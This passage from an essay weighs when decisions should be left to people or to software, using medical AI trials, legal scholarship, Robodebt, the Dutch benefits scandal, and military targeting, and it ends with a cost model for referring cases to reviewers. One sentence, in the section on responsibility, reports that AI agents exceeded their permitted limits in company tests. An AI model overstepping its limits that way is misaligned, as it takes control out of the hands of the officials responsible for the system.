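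A rough calculation from these trials shows how a less accurate examiner can find more disease. Suppose 100 people have retinal damage. If 22 of them see a specialist who never makes a mistake, 22 get a diagnosis. If all 100 have the AI examination, it detects damage in 87, and if 64% of those follow the referral, about 56 reach a specialist. The calculation combines adults from one trial with young people from another and ignores false alarms, but the gap is large enough that considerable error in these figures would not reverse the result.

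The same problem arises in mental health care, though there is less evidence. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, gave a therapy chatbot to about half of 210 adults and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among the depressed participants who used the chatbot, considerably more than among those on the waiting list. Staff monitored the chatbot's messages for safety. The trial did not compare the chatbot with a therapist, so it gives people in Illinois who already have one no reason to switch. But the waiting list is the relevant comparison for people who cannot find a therapist, and the state's law may deny them the better option, the chatbot.

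Evidence on prescriptions is much thinner. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a shortage of clinicians and the cost of appointments as the barriers the pilot is meant to reduce. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States occur because patients don't take their medicines, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. Neither number shows how many deaths faster renewals would prevent. Utah could find out by recording how long patients go without their drugs, with and without the chatbot, but it has left most measures of benefit to later phases of the pilot.

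## Reasons for keeping a human decision and other ways to serve them

A patient might reasonably want a doctor to decide even if software would make fewer mistakes. Several reasons for involving people do not depend on average accuracy, but they support giving people different roles. A person can decide every case, hear appeals against a system's decisions, or control how the system is designed and whether anyone uses it.

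In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi accept that people often decide badly but argue that this doesn't mean machines decide better. They also doubt that anyone has found a reliable way to combine human and machine decision-making. Their argument supports leaving some decisions entirely to people more than it supports adding a human reviewer to an automated system.

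In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq examines the usual reasons for such a right and finds that none justifies a general one. Huq prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system with sound training data that respects fair procedure, privacy and equality. The law professor Cary Coglianese agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the Oxford law professor Adams-Prassl concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR "has failed on all counts", including dignity.

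### Dignity and being heard

Someone about to lose a benefit may want to explain themselves to a person who understands what the loss would mean. Huq cites research by Tom Tyler and others in which people who felt officials had treated them fairly were more willing to obey the law afterwards. Later researchers have challenged that research.

Huq replies that a human decision can be humiliating too. In a crowded court or benefits office, a powerful stranger may go through a person's failings in a few minutes, sometimes in public, and may take a dislike to them. An impersonal system spares people this. Coglianese adds that eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and that customers who use the service are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. But people who have disputes may already be heavier users of eBay, and their reactions to a dispute over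 a purchase are a poor guide to how people feel about losing their home.

Because people differ, offering a hearing on request serves dignity better than having a person make every decision. The many people whose claims succeed have nothing to contest, so they don't need a hearing. When a decision would cause a serious loss, the hearing should come before the decision takes effect. The US Supreme Court required this for ending welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), because a family without money for food cannot wait for an appeal.

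### Mercy and unusual cases

Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only because one conscientious employee looked into it.

Huq responds that if a system lacks a relevant fact, its owner should add that fact for everybody, and that nobody can have a right to mercy because it is a favour that officials may grant. Discretion can also make decisions less consistent. After the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges roughly doubled by one estimate, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

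Better data would help the next applicant but not Taylor, who needed somewhere to live. A society may also want officials who can show mercy even if no individual is entitled to it. Both are reasons to allow appeals to someone who can make exceptions. Having a person decide every case would mean searching thousands of ordinary files for a few unusual ones, and would allow many unjustified exceptions.

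### Values that no outcome measures

Solove and Matsumi's best argument concerns decisions with no correct answer to predict. A university choosing students wants high grades, unusual talents and a varied class, and no formula settles how much of each. A risk score can estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, but not how much that risk should count in the sentence. They also worry that having the score shifts a court's attention from whether the punishment is just to whether the prediction is accurate.

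Huq largely agrees, and considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. The disagreement is about which decisions have one. Huq treats bail and welfare mainly as matters of prediction, while Solove and Matsumi see value judgements in nearly every decision about a person.

Whether a person should decide each case depends partly on whether the value judgement changes from case to case. Bail involves weighing unnecessary jailing against missed court dates, but a legislature could set that weight once, publish it and apply it to everybody, so people should control the design of the system. In sentencing, the right balance between punishment, deterrence and sympathy depends on what the offender did and why, so a person should decide each case.

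### Someone to hold responsible

Holding someone responsible for a system's decisions doesn't require a person to approve each one. An employee who approves them is often the person with the least power over them, and is easy to blame. It makes more sense to hold responsible an official who chose the system, knows its error rates and can suspend it. AI agents exceeded their permitted limits in several companies' tests in 2026, so that official also needs a reliable way to stop the system.

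### One mistake repeated everywhere

Solove and Matsumi argue that human inconsistency can limit the harm of bias, as in the earlier example of a firm that tries a second bank. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will refuse only 0.1% of good applicants. If the lenders use the same software, each still makes as many mistakes, but they all refuse the same 10%, who then cannot borrow at all.

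Requiring a loan officer at each bank would help only if the officers judged independently. A hundred officers who approve whatever the same software recommends would repeat its mistakes. Regulators could do more by keeping one supplier from dominating the market and by making sure that whoever hears appeals does not rely on the same software.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the standard example of harm from removing people from decisions. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services compared benefit recipients' reported income with their tax records. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but according to Information Age, the department divided annual income by 26 and raised a debt if the result did not match what the person had reported.

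Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The student's annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore showed A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when the student had earned nothing.

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports. The government wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to Mitchell, in *Welfare to get human touch after robodebt debacle*. Some people went without food, and some died by suicide. The scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), including A$475 million in compensation that a judge approved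 in June 2026 for about 125,000 people.

Before the automated Robodebt scheme, a compliance officer handled every investigation, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) explains. Officers completed about 20,000 a year. At its peak, the scheme completed about as many in a week by leaving people to prove that they owed nothing. The Royal Commission into the scheme called removing the human element a key factor in the harm. One lawyer, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up its message as "There should have been a human in the loop".

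People were involved in Robodebt at several points. Services Australia, which now runs these benefits, lists an early "manual" stage of the scheme in which staff also used income averaging. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was unlawful without new legislation. In early 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned senior managers that the department was demanding money people did not owe. Tribunals rejected averaging in numerous appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department accepted each of these decisions but kept averaging other people's income. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, three years before the practice stopped.

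An officer who asked employers for payslips would have prevented most of the false debts, but one who merely approved the averaged figures would not have, because the arithmetic was correct and only the method was wrong. Robodebt is therefore good evidence for having staff check facts and for human control over the rules, but weak evidence for requiring a person to approve each result. The Robodebt Royal Commission wanted staff to contact a person before removing a marker of vulnerability from their file. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that it also wanted agencies to publish their algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

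### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

According to an estimate used by a parliamentary inquiry in 2020, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated about 26,000 parents as fraudsters between 2005 and 2019. From 2013, it used a model to score childcare benefit applications by risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official then examined the highest-scoring applications, but the system gave no reasons for the scores.

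The authority also reclaimed the whole year's benefit, often more than €10,000, from parents who could not prove that they had paid a few hundred euros of their own share. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

This case is therefore evidence against requiring a human either at every decision or on appeal, at least when the human has to apply a bad rule. Officials reviewed the flagged files and judges heard the appeals, yet the harm continued for years. People had written the rule that ruined the families the model flagged, and Parliament could have changed it at any time. An outside audit could also have found the use of nationality.

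### The use of force

Nobody can appeal against an air strike, so the remaining options are to have a person make each decision to attack or to control how the weapon is designed. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He reasoned that a machine need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has identified a threat, and that it does not shoot out of fear or revenge. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that would break its coded rules.

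The practical objection to autonomous weapons is that the laws of war require hard judgements. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. Commanders must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and a machine cannot learn what counts as excessive from records of past outcomes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow adds that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. Even Huq sees a possible case for requiring a human decision here, because needing a person for each attack may keep the number of attacks down.

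Human approval is a weak safeguard if the people giving it have poor information. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

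A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Several teams probably worked at once, and planners may have chosen many targets earlier, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. Whatever part AI played, having a person make the final decision did not prevent the children's deaths.

The case for having a person make every decision is still stronger here than in a benefits office, because a wrong strike is irreversible and the judgement changes with each target. That person needs time, current information and real freedom to refuse. Arkin's governor could help in a narrower role, where it could block an attack but not start one. It would need an up-to-date list of schools, which the human planners at Minab may have lacked.

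### Standards, public approval and outside audits

Adams-Prassl (2025), in *Should we ban automated decisions?*, proposes replacing the general right with rules for particular settings. The people affected would help shape a system beforehand and could challenge its decisions afterwards, and its overall effects would be reviewed regularly. A few decisions would stay with humans. For example, the EU's directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, which would have covered the Uber drivers. The human review could still be nominal, but the requirement applies to one serious and fairly rare decision.

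Another option is a performance standard that applies equally to people, systems and combinations of the two. A benefits agency might have to keep wrongful refusals below 3% in every large group of claimants. This directly serves the aim that Huq and Coglianese share. Researchers in the Swedish mammography trial did something similar when they fixed in advance how many extra missed cancers would rule out AI support. Standards work less well where outcomes stay hidden, as with refused loans, and they cannot measure whether a sentence is just.

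Green wants "institutional oversight" to replace reliance on individual reviewers. An agency would first have to justify in writing any use of an algorithm. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm became. Whether the agency could use an algorithm for other decisions would depend on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted.

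| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

An agency that planned to combine people and an algorithm would have to test the combination with volunteers and then with its own staff. After these tests, elected representatives or the public would approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018.

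Nobody has yet shown that this process leads to better decisions. It would probably have stopped Robodebt, because welfare lawyers would have recognised the flaw in averaging as soon as the department published the method. But the public can also reject a good system. Huq describes how local pressure led Flint, Michigan, in 2018 to give up a machine-learning tool for finding dangerous water pipes, after which the city found far fewer of them.

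Outside auditors can detect patterns that someone reviewing single cases would not notice, as researchers did with the biased health software. But they need access to records and some power to act on what they find. Robodebt, for example, continued after several oversight bodies had looked into it.

### When to send a case to a person

Organisations can also automate the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose a benefits system estimates the probability *p* that a claim is ineligible. Let *A* be the harm from refusing an eligible claim, *B* the cost of paying an ineligible one, *r* the cost of a review, and *e* the share of both kinds of claim that the reviewer gets wrong. Without review, the system should choose whichever decision has the lower expected cost:

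cost without review = the smaller of *pB* and (1 − *p*)*A*

cost with review = *e*[*pB* + (1 − *p*)*A*] + *r*

The claim should go to a person only if the second cost is lower. In an invented example, *A* is €2,000, *B* is €1,000, *r* is €60 and the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time.

| Chance the claim is ineligible | Cost without review | Cost with review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €100 | €250 | Pay automatically |
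| 20% | €200 | €240 | Pay automatically |
| 50% | €500 | €210 | Send to a person |
| 80% | €400 | €180 | Send to a person |
| 95% | €100 | €165 | Refuse automatically |

Review is worthwhile between about 24% and 92%. If the reviewer is wrong 30% of the time, the range shrinks to 51% to 79%, and if the reviewer is wrong more than about 45% of the time, no claim is worth reviewing. The error rate that matters is the reviewer's rate on doubtful claims, which may be much higher than on ordinary ones.

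The rule can also account for reasons other than accuracy. Suppose a hearing is worth €100 to someone facing refusal. Subtracting that from the cost of review makes it worthwhile to send likely refusals to a human reviewer up to a probability of about 97%, including the case at 95%.

*Unequal Uncertainty* examines a simpler method, which refers a case to a person whenever the system's uncertainty passes a threshold. Its measure of uncertainty is highest at a probability of 50% and gives claims at 20% and 80% the same score of 0.72. But in the example, only the claim at 80% should go to a person, because wrongly refusing someone does more harm than wrongly paying them.

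The paper also warns that referral can treat groups unequally. Lenders often have less data on minority applicants, so a model's predictions for them will more often be uncertain. More of them will then wait longer for a decision that depends on which loan officer they get. When the question is whether someone will repay a loan or reoffend, the reviewer cannot predict the future any better than the model can. The paper favors, on legal grounds, showing the reviewer every prediction with a warning on the uncertain ones, though it leaves open whether this improves decisions. Referral works best when the reviewer can find out something new, for instance by phoning an employer.

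### Skilled reviewers and appeals

An organisation could let only its best staff override the system, since some bail judges did beat the algorithm. It would have to identify them from their results, because the bail judges' backgrounds revealed little about which of them were better. It takes about 200 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish someone whose overrides are right 60% of the time from someone whose overrides are right half the time. At the bail judges' override rate of 18%, each person would have to decide roughly 1,100 cases. This is feasible in a busy office where outcomes soon become clear, but not for a judge who rarely learns what a jailed defendant would have done.

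Appeals let the people affected choose which cases get reviewed, and they often have information the system lacks. Huq objects that the wrong people may appeal. Those with money, education or nerve are more likely to do so, and some of them will lie.

Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the wrongly refused people appeal, and so do 10% of the other 900. If the reviewer accepts 80% of the good appeals and 20% of the bad ones, the appeals correct 40 errors and create 18. If only a fifth of the wrongly refused people appeal, the appeals correct 16 errors and still create 18. An agency can improve these numbers by explaining each refusal clearly and making appeals free and simple. It could also offer a hearing automatically when a claim narrowly fails, so that fewer people miss out because they don't know how to appeal.

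Successful appeals should also lead to changes in the system. The Australian tribunals found the flaw in Robodebt years before the government stopped using the scheme. A law could require that, once a set number of appeals have succeeded on the same ground, the agency suspend the automated rule until a court or an outside auditor has examined it.
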